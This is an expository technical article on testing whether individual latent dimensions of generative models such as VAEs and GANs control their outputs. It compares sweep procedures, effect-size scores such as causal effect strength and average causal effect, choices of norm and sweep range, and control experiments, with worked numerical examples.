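# Testing whether individual latent dimensions control the outputs of generative models

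## Latent dimensions, decoders and the reason to intervene

A generative model is a program that produces new examples of the kind of data it learned from, such as images, rows of a table, the paths of cars on a motorway, or passages of text. Many of these models build each output from a short list of numbers called the latent vector. Each number in the list is a latent dimension, and the decoder is the part of the model that maps the whole list to an output. The numbers are called latent because they don't appear in the data. Training produces them, and usually nobody labels them, so a developer has to experiment to find out what each one does.

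To test a latent dimension, an experimenter starts from one latent vector (the anchor), sets that dimension to a series of values while keeping the others fixed, decodes each resulting vector, and compares the outputs with the output at the anchor. Such a series is a sweep, often called a latent traversal in the literature. A sweep along one dimension may turn a face from left to right, while a sweep along another dimension of the same model may change nothing.

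### The variational autoencoder

Many of the methods for scoring sweeps were developed for the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, that are trained together. The encoder takes a data point $x$ and outputs a posterior mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a posterior variance $\sigma_j^2(x)$ for each latent dimension $j$. These define a bell curve over the values that the dimension might take for this input. The model draws a value from the curve, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and the decoder turns the vector of these values into an approximation of $x$.

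The model also has a prior, a distribution over latent vectors that does not depend on any input. It is usually a standard normal in every dimension, with mean 0 and variance 1. After training, a user can generate a new data point without the encoder by drawing a vector from the prior and decoding it. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) lists filling in missing entries, detecting anomalies and producing synthetic records among the current uses of VAEs on tabular data. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) trained a VAE on about 44,600 real highway manoeuvres so that engineers could generate traffic situations for testing automated vehicles.

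Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's posterior, $p(z)$ is the prior, and $p(x\mid z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original data point given the latent vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from the prior. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that the negative of this sum never exceeds the log probability that the model gives to $x$, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on that log probability.

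### Active and collapsed dimensions

The two terms pull against each other, and the outcome can differ from one latent dimension to the next. With normal curves the KL term splits into a separate cost for each dimension:

$$\mathrm{KL}_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \ln\sigma_j^2 - 1\big)$$

The KL term for a dimension is zero only when the posterior mean is 0 and the variance is 1. If that holds for every input, the decoder receives only noise from that dimension. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe each dimension as a noisy channel. To send information through it, the encoder has to spread the posterior means apart across inputs or shrink the posterior variances, and either change raises the KL term. For example, a posterior with mean 1 and variance 0.01 has a KL term of about 2.3 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The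 loss falls only if the reconstruction improves by more than that.

When a dimension improves reconstruction by less than its KL penalty, training pushes its posterior back to the prior. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) average $\mathrm{KL}_j$ over the data and call a dimension informative if the average exceeds a chosen threshold and collapsed if it is vanishingly small. Informative dimensions are also commonly called "active". A collapsed dimension should have almost no effect on the output, since it carries only noise and any response to noise by the decoder would make the reconstruction worse. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) accordingly expect dimensions with near-zero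 KL to have near-zero causal effect strength, their term for the average size of the output change over a sweep.

In 2017, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced *β-VAE*, which multiplies the KL term by a constant β greater than 1. Each nat of information must then improve reconstruction β times as much as in a standard VAE to be worth encoding. As a result, the model uses fewer dimensions, and its outputs can lose fine detail. It first encodes the information that most improves reconstruction. Burgess and colleagues demonstrated this order with a simplified model of small white shapes on a black background, gradually raising the model's total capacity during training. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only the shape's horizontal and vertical position. It began to encode size at around 6 nats. The reconstructions also had the right kind of shape by 15.4 nats and the right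 rotation by 23.8.

That order makes sense for a loss that compares pixels, because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place matches almost nothing in the original. It also means that whether a dimension counts as "active" depends on the loss. A property that people care about can end up without a dimension if it covers few pixels, and no sweep of the finished model will then find one.

### The aggregate posterior and disentanglement

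So far each posterior has belonged to a single input. Averaging the posteriors over all $N$ data points gives the aggregate posterior,

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} q(z\mid x_n)$$

which is the distribution of latent vectors that the decoder actually met in training. Latent vectors unlike any of these are off-support, and training puts no direct constraint on what the decoder does with them.

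The aggregate posterior can look very different from the individual posteriors. Suppose a dimension has a posterior variance of 0.01 for every input, and its posterior means are normally distributed across the dataset with mean 0 and variance 0.99. The two variances add, so the aggregate posterior is a standard normal. A collapsed dimension has the same aggregate posterior but carries no information about the input, while the first dimension carries about 2.3 nats per input. A histogram of sampled latent values would look the same for both. Separating active from collapsed dimensions therefore requires the posterior means and variances for each input.

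A latent representation is disentangled when separate dimensions correspond to separate factors of variation in the data. One dimension might follow the position of a lamp, for example, and change little when anything else in the scene changes. Disentanglement differs from collapse, which concerns how much information a dimension carries. A common score for disentanglement is DCI, from Eastwood and Williams's *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018). When the true factors are known, DCI measures how much each latent dimension contributes to predicting each factor. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) describes its three parts: disentanglement (each dimension captures at most one factor), completeness (a single dimension captures each factor) and informativeness (how well the latent vector predicts the factors).

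### Reading a coordinate and setting it

DCI and the wider family of methods known as probing both make predictions from latent vectors. A probe is a simple regression that predicts a property of the data from a trained model's latent vectors. Its score is usually $R^2$, the share of the property's variance that the prediction explains. Mammen and colleagues fitted linear probes to the ten-dimensional latent space of their driving model and recovered a car's initial sideways position with an $R^2$ of 0.952. The same procedure on random vectors scored about zero, so the latent vectors do contain information about the car's position.

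It is less clear what we can learn about the model from a probe's result. Mammen and colleagues also ran their probes on principal component analysis, a linear compression of the same manoeuvres with no decoder network. The best single component predicted initial sideways position with an $R^2$ of 0.676, against 0.762 for the best single latent dimension of the VAE. For the change in speed over the manoeuvre, the linear compression did much better than the VAE, with an $R^2$ of 0.767 against 0.501. Much of what a probe finds is there because any decent compression of the data would keep it.

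A worse problem is that a probe can predict an output property from a latent dimension that the decoder ignores. In a toy example, the decoder draws a grey square with brightness $0.5 + 0.1\,z_1$ and gives its second input, $z_2$, a weight of zero. The encoder happens to fill $z_2$ with a noisy copy of $z_1$, so the two have a correlation of 0.9 across the dataset. A linear probe will then predict brightness from $z_2$ with an $R^2$ of 0.81, which most people would count as a good result. But changing $z_2$ from −3 to 3 has no effect on the brightness, while the same change to $z_1$ raises it from 0.2 to 0.8.

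A well-trained VAE should seldom contain this exact case, because $z_2$ increases the KL term without improving the reconstruction. A similar case, in which two factors are correlated, is much harder to remove by training and is common in real datasets. Suppose $z_1$ sets the square's brightness and $z_2$ its size, and most bright squares in the data are large. Both dimensions help the reconstruction, so both stay active. A probe can predict brightness from $z_2$ because large squares are mostly bright, but sweeping $z_2$ changes the size and not the brightness.

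Setting $z_2$ works where reading it fails because the experimenter, not the encoder, chooses its value, which breaks its link with $z_1$. Every other input to the decoder stays the same, a degree of control that experiments on people or animals almost never reach, so any change in the output must come from the decoder's use of $z_2$. This conclusion applies only to the decoder and the anchors that the experimenter tried. We would need further argument to show whether the dimension also represents something a person would recognise.

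Mammen and colleagues give the same reason for adding interventions to their protocol. In their model, the two methods largely agreed, and the dimensions that stood out in probing also gave the clearest responses in sweeps. For six of the ten dimensions, the value the dimension was set to had a correlation of no more than 0.39 with any of the twelve physical quantities. The agreement is reassuring about that model, but the probes alone could not have established it.

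### From a figure to a measurement

Sweeps were first used as illustrations. In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator, which serves as the decoder, is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from real data. They pointed out that ordinary GAN training does not force the generator to use a given latent code, and they added a loss term that encourages this. As evidence, they showed rows of handwritten digits in which one code varied from left to right while the others stayed fixed. One code changed the digit, another changed its slant, and a third changed its width. In a GAN without the extra term, varying the code produced changes with no clear meaning. Chen and colleagues credited earlier work on a model called DC-IGN with the same check.

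The β-VAE paper used the same kind of figure to compare models. Higgins and colleagues swept single dimensions from −3 to 3 on photographs of celebrities. In their model, one dimension turned the head and changed little else, while in an ordinary VAE the dimension that turned the head also changed emotion, glasses and apparent gender. They suggested visual inspection as one way of choosing β. They also proposed a numerical score, but they computed it from the encoder alone, using a classifier to predict which factor a set of image pairs shared from the differences between posterior means.

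Burgess and colleagues then varied the latent dimensions of two models trained on images of a single blurred dot on a black canvas. The β-VAE used two dimensions for the dot's two coordinates, and small steps along either one moved the dot slightly. The ordinary VAE spread the same information over four dimensions. Along these, the dot moved smoothly for a while and then jumped, and near the jumps the decoder sometimes produced two dots.

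A reader can see all this in a figure, which is why the figures lasted. Eastwood and Williams observed in 2018 that visual inspection was still the standard form of evaluation, and it remains in use. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) sorts its sweeps by eye into categories, the first of which is "No noticeable changes". But visual inspection does not scale to hundreds of dimensions and anchors, and two people may disagree about what counts as noticeable. It also doesn't work when the model's output is a row of a table.

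Lang and colleagues, who work with tables as well as images, replace the picture with a matrix of numbers. For each input, they sweep one latent dimension at a time, decode the results, and compute the variance of each output feature over the sweep. They then average these variances over inputs to get a matrix with a row for each latent dimension and a column for each feature. Each entry is approximately the squared slope of the decoder multiplied by the variance of the swept values, so it depends on the range the experimenter chooses as well as on the model. Researchers could ignore this dependence when they only inspected a printed row of faces.

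One number per dimension is not enough to describe its effect, as the early figures already suggest. A sweep should be judged by the size, shape and selectivity of the response. Size identifies collapsed dimensions, which have little or no effect on the output. Shape is whether equal steps in the latent value produce equal changes in the output or, as with the jumping dot, little change over a long range and then a sudden jump. Selectivity is how far the dimension changes one attribute without changing others. In the ordinary VAE, the dimension that rotated the head had a clearly visible effect, but it also changed the expression and the glasses.

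## Running a sweep and measuring the size of the output change

The size of the output change is simpler to compute than shape or selectivity, but published sizes are hard to compare because experimenters may choose different starting points, ways of moving the coordinate and measures of distance between outputs. Any of these choices can change the measured size severalfold, even for the same dimension of the same model.

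### The procedure

To measure the effect of dimension $k$, an experimenter works through five steps:

1. Choose an anchor $z$ and decode it to get a reference output $D(z)$.
2. Choose a series of values for coordinate $k$, usually evenly spaced.
3. For each value, copy the anchor, change coordinate $k$ to that value, leave every other coordinate alone, and decode the copy.
4. Measure how far each output lies from the reference output.
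5. Average these distances over the series, then repeat from many anchors and average again.

Holding the other coordinates fixed during a sweep includes holding their random noise fixed. Drawing a fresh sample from a VAE's posterior at every step moves all the coordinates at once, so even a dimension that the decoder ignores will seem to have an effect. Drawing one sample per anchor and reusing it for the whole sweep avoids this problem. For the same reason, comparing the decoder's mean outputs is better than comparing random samples from $p(x\mid z)$.

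### Choosing the anchor

For a VAE, the obvious anchor is an encoded data point, either its posterior mean or a sample from its posterior. The mean gives the same result every time, and Roy and colleagues used it in their 2026 study. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (2022) instead encoded an image of a handwritten digit, sampled one latent vector from the posterior, set one coordinate to zero, and then moved that coordinate from −5 to 5 in ten steps while holding the others at their sampled values. In a well-trained model, the two anchors should differ less than one might expect, because a sample falls far from the mean only in dimensions with a large posterior variance, and the decoder has learned to ignore most of those.

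Mammen and colleagues used a single anchor for their driving model, the mean latent vector of the training set. This takes little compute and gives one clean curve per dimension, but it describes the decoder at only one point. Their data contain six kinds of manoeuvre, some to the left and some to the right, and the mean can fall in a gap between these groups, where the decoder had few training examples.

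A related shortcut is to set all the other coordinates to zero. *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025), a study of fluid flow, mentions this option but keeps the other coordinate at the value it had for an example snapshot. Little depended on the choice there, because the flow was periodic and had few really different states. With more varied data it can decide the result. Suppose an output equals $z_1 z_2$. Starting from an anchor with $z_2 = 0$, a sweep of $z_1$ changes nothing. If the experimenter averages over anchors whose $z_2$ values follow a standard normal distribution, the mean absolute change is about 0.8 times the average distance that $z_1$ moved. (Even then the average hides the interaction, since it doesn't reveal that the effect of $z_1$ depends on $z_2$.)

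The last common choice of anchor is a draw from the prior. A GAN usually has no encoder, so there is little alternative. For a VAE, prior draws suit an experimenter who cares about newly generated examples. If the aggregate posterior does not fill the prior, though, some anchors are off-support before the sweep begins.

### Setting a value or adding a shift

Setting $z_k$ to 2 and adding 2 to $z_k$ are the same operation only at an anchor where $z_k$ is 0. If a sweep sets $z_k$ to values spread evenly from −3 to 3, an anchor at 0 moves an average distance of 1.5. An anchor at 2 changes by between −5 and 1, an average distance of about 2.2, so it contributes a larger effect even if the decoder responds identically everywhere. Adding the same amount to $z_k$ at every anchor avoids this problem, but adding 3 takes the anchor at 2 to 5, where the decoder may have had no training.

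Some sweeps use a fixed range of values, while others scale the range to the spread of each dimension. Roy and colleagues (2025) set each dimension to values between −3 and 3. Mammen and colleagues shifted each dimension by up to three of its standard deviations across the training set, and the 2026 version of causal effect strength also scales its range to each dimension's spread.

### Two versions of causal effect strength

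The 2025 study defines causal effect strength (CES) as

$$\mathrm{CES}_{2025}(k) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert D(z) - D(\tilde z_k)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

where $z$ is the encoded input, $\tilde z_k$ is the same vector with dimension $k$ changed, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over inputs. The double bars with a square mean that one squares the change in every pixel and adds up the results.

The formula does not define $\tilde z_k$. Roy and colleagues variously describe it as the result of a unit perturbation, the vector with dimension $k$ at a fixed value, and a sweep from −3 to 3. These definitions give different CES values. Suppose the decoder is linear, a one-unit change in $z_k$ produces a summed squared output change of $s^2$, and the encoded values of $z_k$ follow a standard normal distribution. A unit shift then gives a CES of $s^2$, setting $z_k$ to 3 for every input gives $10s^2$, and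 averaging over an even sweep from −3 to 3 gives $4s^2$. The ranking of active dimensions within one model would probably be the same under each definition, but reproducing the published values requires knowing which one the code uses.

The 2026 study is more explicit:

$$\mathrm{CES}_{2026}(k) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{51}\sum_{v}\frac{1}{n}\lVert D(\tilde z_{k,v}) - D(\mu)\rVert_1\right]$$

The anchor is the posterior mean $\mu$, the sum runs over 51 evenly spaced values $v$, and $n$ is the number of outputs. The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute changes, so CES is now the mean absolute change per output. In the older version, a colour image with 12,288 values would tend to score higher than a grey one with 4,096 just because the sum has more terms. Dividing by $n$ removes this effect. Roy and colleagues warned in 2025 that colour images produce much larger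 differences than their black-and-white shapes. Scores from one version cannot in general be converted to the other.

A decoder with two latent dimensions and two outputs shows how much depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of changes into one number:

$$D(z_1, z_2) = (2z_1,\; z_1 + 0.5z_2)$$

Shift each dimension in turn by −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. A shift of 3 in $z_1$ changes the outputs by 6 and 3, and the same shift in $z_2$ changes them by 0 and 1.5. Averaging over the five shifts gives these scores:

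| Score | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change per output | 2.7 | 0.45 | 6 |
| Euclidean distance | 4.02 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Summed squared change | 22.5 | 1.125 | 20 |

Every row uses the same decoder, anchor and shifts, but $z_1$ is 6 times as strong as $z_2$ by the 2026 norm and 20 times as strong by the 2025 norm.

When a model has many outputs, the choice of norm can reverse the ranking of two dimensions. Suppose a model has 100 outputs, and dimension A changes one of them by 10 while dimension B changes all of them by 0.2. The mean absolute change is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, so B looks twice as strong. The summed squared change is 100 for A and 4 for B, so A looks 25 times as strong. The same might happen in a face model if one dimension adds glasses and another slightly brightens the whole picture. Neither norm is wrong, but a squared norm favours concentrated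 changes, so anyone who reports only one ranking should say which norm produced it.

### Variance over the sweep

Lang and colleagues' matrix method, Feature Variance Heterogeneity via Latent Traversal (FVH-LT), moves the chosen dimension through $L$ evenly spaced values while holding the others fixed at a draw from the posterior. It then measures the spread of the outputs over the sweep instead of their distance from a reference output.

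In the example above, the shifts have a sample variance of 5.625, and each entry is that number times a squared slope:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 22.5 | 5.625 |
| $z_2$ | 0 | 1.41 |

The matrix keeps something that CES averages away, namely that $z_2$ leaves the first output alone.

Lang and colleagues recommend training the model several times from different random starts and averaging the matrices. They used ten runs for most datasets. The numbering of latent dimensions is arbitrary, so dimension 1 in one run may correspond to dimension 3 in another. The algorithm therefore picks out the informative dimensions in each run and matches those whose rows correlate most strongly across runs before averaging.

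For a decoder that is close to a straight line near the anchor, with $J_{jk}$ as the slope of feature $j$ with respect to dimension $k$, each entry is

$$s_{jk}^2 \approx J_{jk}^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(\delta), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\delta) = \frac{a^2 L(L+1)}{3(L-1)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the shift and the sweep runs from $-a$ to $a$. For $a = 3$, the variance of the shifts is 5.625 with five values, 3.18 with 51, and 3 in the limit of a very fine grid. A coarse grid thus nearly doubles every entry. That does no harm to comparisons within one matrix, but it spoils comparisons between two studies with different grids.

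The sweep takes on the order of $RnKL(c_{\mathrm{dec}} + p)$ operations for $R$ training runs, $n$ inputs, $K$ dimensions, $L$ values per dimension and $p$ features, where $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the number of operations in one decoder pass. For a training set of 3,918 white wines, with ten dimensions and 51 values each, a single model would need about 2 million decoder passes, and ten models 20 million. This is easy with small decoders, since the passes are independent and can run in parallel. For a large image decoder, an experimenter would normally sweep from a random subset of the inputs.

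### Finite changes and slopes

The slopes $J_{jk}$ form the Jacobian of the decoder, a table with one row per output and one column per latent dimension. Column $k$ gives the change in every output per unit of $z_k$, for very small changes in $z_k$. A sweep uses finite changes, but the output changes it measures per unit of $z_k$ are close to column $k$ when the decoder is nearly linear over the range of the sweep.

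Roy and colleagues work out the relation for their 2026 score. For a locally linear decoder and a sweep from $-a$ to $a$ around the anchor,

$$\mathrm{CES}(k) \approx \frac{\lVert J_k\rVert_1}{n}\cdot\frac{a}{2}$$

because the average distance moved is $a/2$. In the two-output example, the column for $z_1$ is $(2, 1)$, its mean absolute value is 1.5, and the formula gives 2.25. The five-value sweep gave 2.7 because two of its five values sit at the extreme ends. With 51 values the result is 2.29.

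If only the slopes are needed, estimating them can take much less computation than a sweep. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, define the influence of a latent dimension as the squared length of its column in the decoder's Jacobian $J$. To estimate it, they draw a random vector $v$ with one independent standard normal entry per output and compute $J^\top v$ by automatic differentiation. Because the entries of $v$ are independent with variance 1, the expected square of the $k$-th entry of $J^\top v$ equals the squared length of column $k$. One backward pass through the decoder therefore gives an estimate for every latent dimension, and Rao and colleagues found that eight random vectors were enough for their image datasets. A sweep of ten dimensions with 51 values each takes 510 forward passes per anchor, and each added dimension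 takes 51 more. They needed a faster method because they were ranking the many latent coordinates of image generators to see which ones help reveal whether a picture was in the training data.

A slope describes the decoder only near the anchor. Suppose an output is $\tanh(z_k)$, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. At an anchor of 3 the slope is about 0.01, so the dimension seems to have almost no effect. Yet setting $z_k$ to −3 changes the output by almost 2, nearly its whole range. Roy and colleagues (2025) preferred finite changes for a similar reason, arguing that they better reflect how a model behaves under perturbations of realistic size. Their argument is sound, but a sweep from −3 to 3 is realistic only for a dimension whose values cover that range. Where computing time allows, it makes sense to compute both the slope and the sweep. If the slope predicts the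 sweep well, the decoder is close to linear over the range swept, and the slope is enough and takes less computation.

### Average causal effect

An earlier score keeps the sign of the effect. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, defined the average causal effect of setting an input $x_i$ of a network to a value $\alpha$ as

$$\mathrm{ACE}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \mathrm{baseline}_i$$

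The notation $do(x_i = \alpha)$, from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, means setting the input $x_i$ to $\alpha$ from outside. The expectation averages the output $y$ over the other inputs. The baseline is the average of this expectation over all values of $\alpha$ in the input's range, so an input that doesn't change the average output gets a score of zero at every value of $\alpha$.

The sweep produces a curve for each pair of input and output. In the two-output example, with anchors centred on zero, the effect of $z_2$ on the second output rises in a straight line from −1.5 at $\alpha = -3$ to 1.5 at $\alpha = 3$. A CES score would give the size of this effect but not its direction.

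ACE also averages the outputs over anchors before subtracting, while CES measures a distance at each anchor and then averages the distances. For the output $z_1 z_2$, raising $z_1$ increases the output when $z_2$ is positive and lowers it when $z_2$ is negative. If $z_2$ is centred on zero, these effects cancel and the ACE of $z_1$ is zero everywhere, but its CES is well above zero. A flat ACE curve therefore doesn't show that the decoder ignores a dimension.

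Chattopadhyay and colleagues also discuss the link to slopes, since at a single anchor the effect of a tiny shift, divided by the size of the shift, is the partial derivative. They object that this derivative can falsely suggest a zero effect where the function is flat, and that it depends on the values of the other inputs. For ordinary networks, they approximated the average output over those inputs with a second-order expansion around the mean input, then fitted a polynomial to the resulting curve. For a VAE decoder, they did not need this approximation because they could sample the latent dimensions and average the decoded images directly.

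### Deciding what to measure on the output

All the scores so far compare lists of output numbers, and they depend on the units of those numbers as much as on the norm. Recording the first output of the example in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its slope from 2 to 20 and the ratio between the two mean absolute changes from 6 to 42.

The usual remedy for tables is to standardise each feature by dividing it by its standard deviation in the data. This makes changes in age and income comparable, but it can overweight rare categories. A yes-or-no column that is true for 1% of the rows has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a flip from no to yes counts as a change of about ten standard deviations.

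It is safest to compare CES values within a dataset, because the units can differ between datasets. In their 2026 comparison, Roy and colleagues standardised the continuous columns of their tables but left the pixels of their images at their raw values between 0 and 1. One unit of change is therefore a standard deviation in a continuous column but the whole distance from black to white in a pixel. The images are also mostly black background, and the score averages over all 4,096 pixels, so a dimension that completely erased a white shape of 200 pixels would score only about 0.05. Roy and colleagues argue that CES comparisons between tables and images are "unconditionally valid" because the formula does not depend on how the features are grouped, but this does not correct for the difference in units.

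Pixel differences also match human judgement poorly, since a slight shift in position can produce a larger difference than a change of expression. A perceptual distance is meant to correct for this by comparing the activations that two images produce in a network trained for image recognition. It misses differences that this network doesn't detect, so it works better for photographs of everyday objects than for images such as medical scans.

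When the output describes something physical, one can measure a quantity of interest instead of a general-purpose distance. Mammen and colleagues fit a simple driving model to each decoded trajectory and extract twelve quantities, such as initial position and final speed. They then shift one latent dimension by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 in either direction, divide the change in each quantity by its standard deviation across the dataset, and treat a result above 0.1 as practically significant. A test engineer can use these results directly, but they miss any change outside the twelve quantities.

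Premachandran, Bhuyan and Tadesse (2026), in *Pic2Spec*, measured two properties of the same output. Their model takes an ordinary microscope image of a single cell and predicts its Raman spectrum, a curve of 573 values whose peaks reflect the molecules in the cell. They shifted each of 100 latent dimensions by one standard deviation and computed

$$I_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\big|\lVert r^{+}\rVert_2 - \lVert r\rVert_2\big|\,\big], \qquad C_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\rho^{+} - \rho|\,\big]$$

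where $r$ is the spectrum before the shift and $r^{+}$ the spectrum after it. $I_k$ measures the change in overall intensity. $C_k$ measures the change in composition through $\rho$, the share of the total signal that lies at a band near 1020 cm⁻¹ (the unit in which chemists label positions along the spectrum).

The mean absolute change in a spectrum does not distinguish a change in total signal from a change in composition. If a shift turns a two-band spectrum from $(3, 1)$ into $(6, 2)$, the signal doubles and the composition stays the same. If it turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1, 3)$, the total stays the same and the composition reverses. The mean absolute change is 2 in both cases, although a chemist would regard them as completely different events.

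In the latent spaces that Premachandran and colleagues examined, most dimensions had composition scores of roughly 0.005 to 0.015, and a few reached 0.02 to 0.035. The stronger dimensions altered particular bands in a similar way across several test cells. Even after a shift of three standard deviations, the spectra had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals, so comparing whole spectra by that measure would have made the change look negligible.

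Their intensity score is harder to interpret. The main text defines it as the average shift across the spectrum, but the supplement defines it as the change in Euclidean length shown above. A change from $(2, 2)$ to $(3, 1)$ has an average shift of zero, but the length rises from 2.83 to 3.16 because one peak has become sharper. Before training, the researchers scaled every measured spectrum to the same total area, apart from random rescaling of up to 10% in the extra copies they made to enlarge the dataset. This removed most of the real differences in total signal between cells, so $I_k$ may well partly reflect sharper or flatter peaks. The composition score has a narrower limitation, since it would be zero for a dimension that rearranged the other bands but left the share at 1020 cm⁻¹ unchanged. The researchers describe the two kinds of variation as only partly separate, which seems fair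 because the few dimensions with strong composition effects also covered a wider range of intensity scores.

### Controls

A score of 0.03 is hard to interpret without knowing roughly what the same procedure would give for a dimension that has no effect. A VAE often contains such a dimension. In *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (2020), sweeps from −2 to 2 on a model of celebrity faces produced almost no visible change in any dimension ranked below the 27th. These dimensions had collapsed, with a KL close to zero. If a collapsed dimension scores well above zero, the first thing to check is whether the code draws fresh noise at each step or changes the wrong coordinate. If the code is correct, the decoder may be responding to values outside the range it was trained on.

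A second control is to move the same distance in a random direction, which mixes all the coordinates, instead of along one coordinate. This control is more useful for judging whether a dimension does something distinctive than for judging the size of its effect. If the decoder is linear, the expected squared effect of a random direction equals the average squared effect of the single dimensions, so a dimension that beats random directions is only stronger than average. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) compared random directions in an image generator called BigGAN with directions computed from the network's weights. Each computed direction showed one prominent change, while each random direction had a complex effect. One random direction, for example, rotated the object, zoomed and altered the background at once.

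The distribution of the random directions also matters. In a model with four active dimensions out of ten, a direction drawn uniformly has on average 60% of its squared length in dimensions that don't affect the output, which makes it an unfairly weak baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) describes the same problem in language models, whose internal activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and proposes random directions that follow the mean and covariance of real activations. For a VAE, one could scale each coordinate of the random direction by the standard deviation of that dimension's posterior means, which removes the collapsed dimensions from the comparison.

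Work on steering uses stricter comparisons. In steering, a researcher changes a language model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, usually one computed from pairs of contrasting examples. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares this direction with uniformly random directions, with random directions inside the eight main axes of variation, and with directions computed from the same pairs after randomly flipping the sign of each difference. The uniformly random directions preserve only the original's length, while the sign-flipped ones preserve nearly everything about how it was built except the consistent link to the behaviour. But a sign-flipped direction can still partly align with the original, which makes the comparison less clear.

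*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds a control that carries over well to decoders. It compares each real direction with random directions that disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the intended behaviour, while the matched random directions had effects near zero. For a decoder, the equivalent would be to scale each random direction until it changes the whole output as much as the dimension under test, then compare how much each changes the property of interest.

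The procedure also needs a positive control, a dimension known to affect the output, to show that it can detect an effect at all. For this purpose, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a VAE on handwritten digits with ten additional inputs that specify which digit the decoder should draw. As expected, the input for each digit had a positive effect on the pixels where that digit appears. They then fixed the digit at 8 and swept the ordinary latent dimensions from −3 to 3. One dimension seemed to rotate the digit and another to scale it, while the rest had no discernible effect. These null results are easier to believe because the same method had detected the effects of the digit inputs.

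In another experiment, a network had learned to classify sequences whose labels depended on the first three values, but the researchers' method gave the third value an effect of zero. To check this result, they replaced each value in turn with random noise. Over a million test sequences, noise in the first value changed 1,956 predictions, noise in the second changed 9, and noise in the third changed none, so the network was ignoring the third value.

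A low score can also result from an unsuitable test, as in a 2025 study by Roy and colleagues. One of their models was a VQ-VAE, a VAE variant that replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. On simple white shapes, its average CES was 0.166, against 8.231 for a standard VAE, yet it had the lowest reconstruction error of all the models. A decoder can't reconstruct images from a latent representation it doesn't use, so the test must be at fault. Roy and colleagues conclude that continuous interventions don't suit discrete latent spaces. A likely reason is that changing a coordinate often leaves the same codebook entry nearest, so the decoder receives the same input as before. Swapping one codebook entry for another would be a suitable positive control.

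## Posterior variance and the choice of sweep range

With a linear decoder, doubling the width of a sweep doubles the measured effect. The ranking of a model's dimensions can therefore depend on how wide a sweep each one gets, and researchers use at least six different rules to set the width.

### The rules in use

The simplest rule is to sweep each dimension from −3 to 3, as Roy and colleagues did in 2025. A standard normal variable falls in that interval 99.7% of the time, so the sweep covers nearly all the values a user would draw from the prior. But the range does not depend on where the encoder maps the data.

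Lang and colleagues found that ranges centred on each input's posterior mean were more effective at identifying informative dimensions than fixed ranges. When the means lie far from 0, a fixed range can miss the values that the decoder mostly received in training. They describe setting the width either as a multiple of the input's posterior standard deviation or with the same half-width for every dimension. Their experiments used 15 posterior standard deviations for simulated tables, 5 units for real tables and 1 unit for celebrity faces. For handwritten digits, they kept a fixed range from −2 to 2.

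The sweep from −2 to 2 may have been too narrow. In one version of their digit model, seven dimensions were informative, with posterior variances below 0.1 and an average KL of about 8 nats. A posterior with a variance of 0.01 reaches 8 nats only if its mean is about 3.5 away from 0, and even with a variance of 0.0001 the mean must be 2.8 away. If the model they swept was similar, the sweep would have missed many of the encoded values.

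Scaling the width by the posterior deviation makes the sweep widest where the decoder receives the least information, because informative dimensions have narrow posteriors and collapsed dimensions have a deviation of about 1. At 15 deviations, a dimension with a posterior deviation of 0.1 moves by up to 1.5, and a collapsed dimension moves by up to 15. This did no visible harm in the simulated tables, where collapsed dimensions still did not look informative. This result suggests that the decoders ignored them even far outside the training range.

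Mammen and colleagues based the sweep range on the dataset instead, going three standard deviations either side of the training mean. This range adapts to each dimension's scale but can still include gaps in the data. They trained one of their ten dimensions to have a separate centre for each type of manoeuvre, and values between two centres may be rare.

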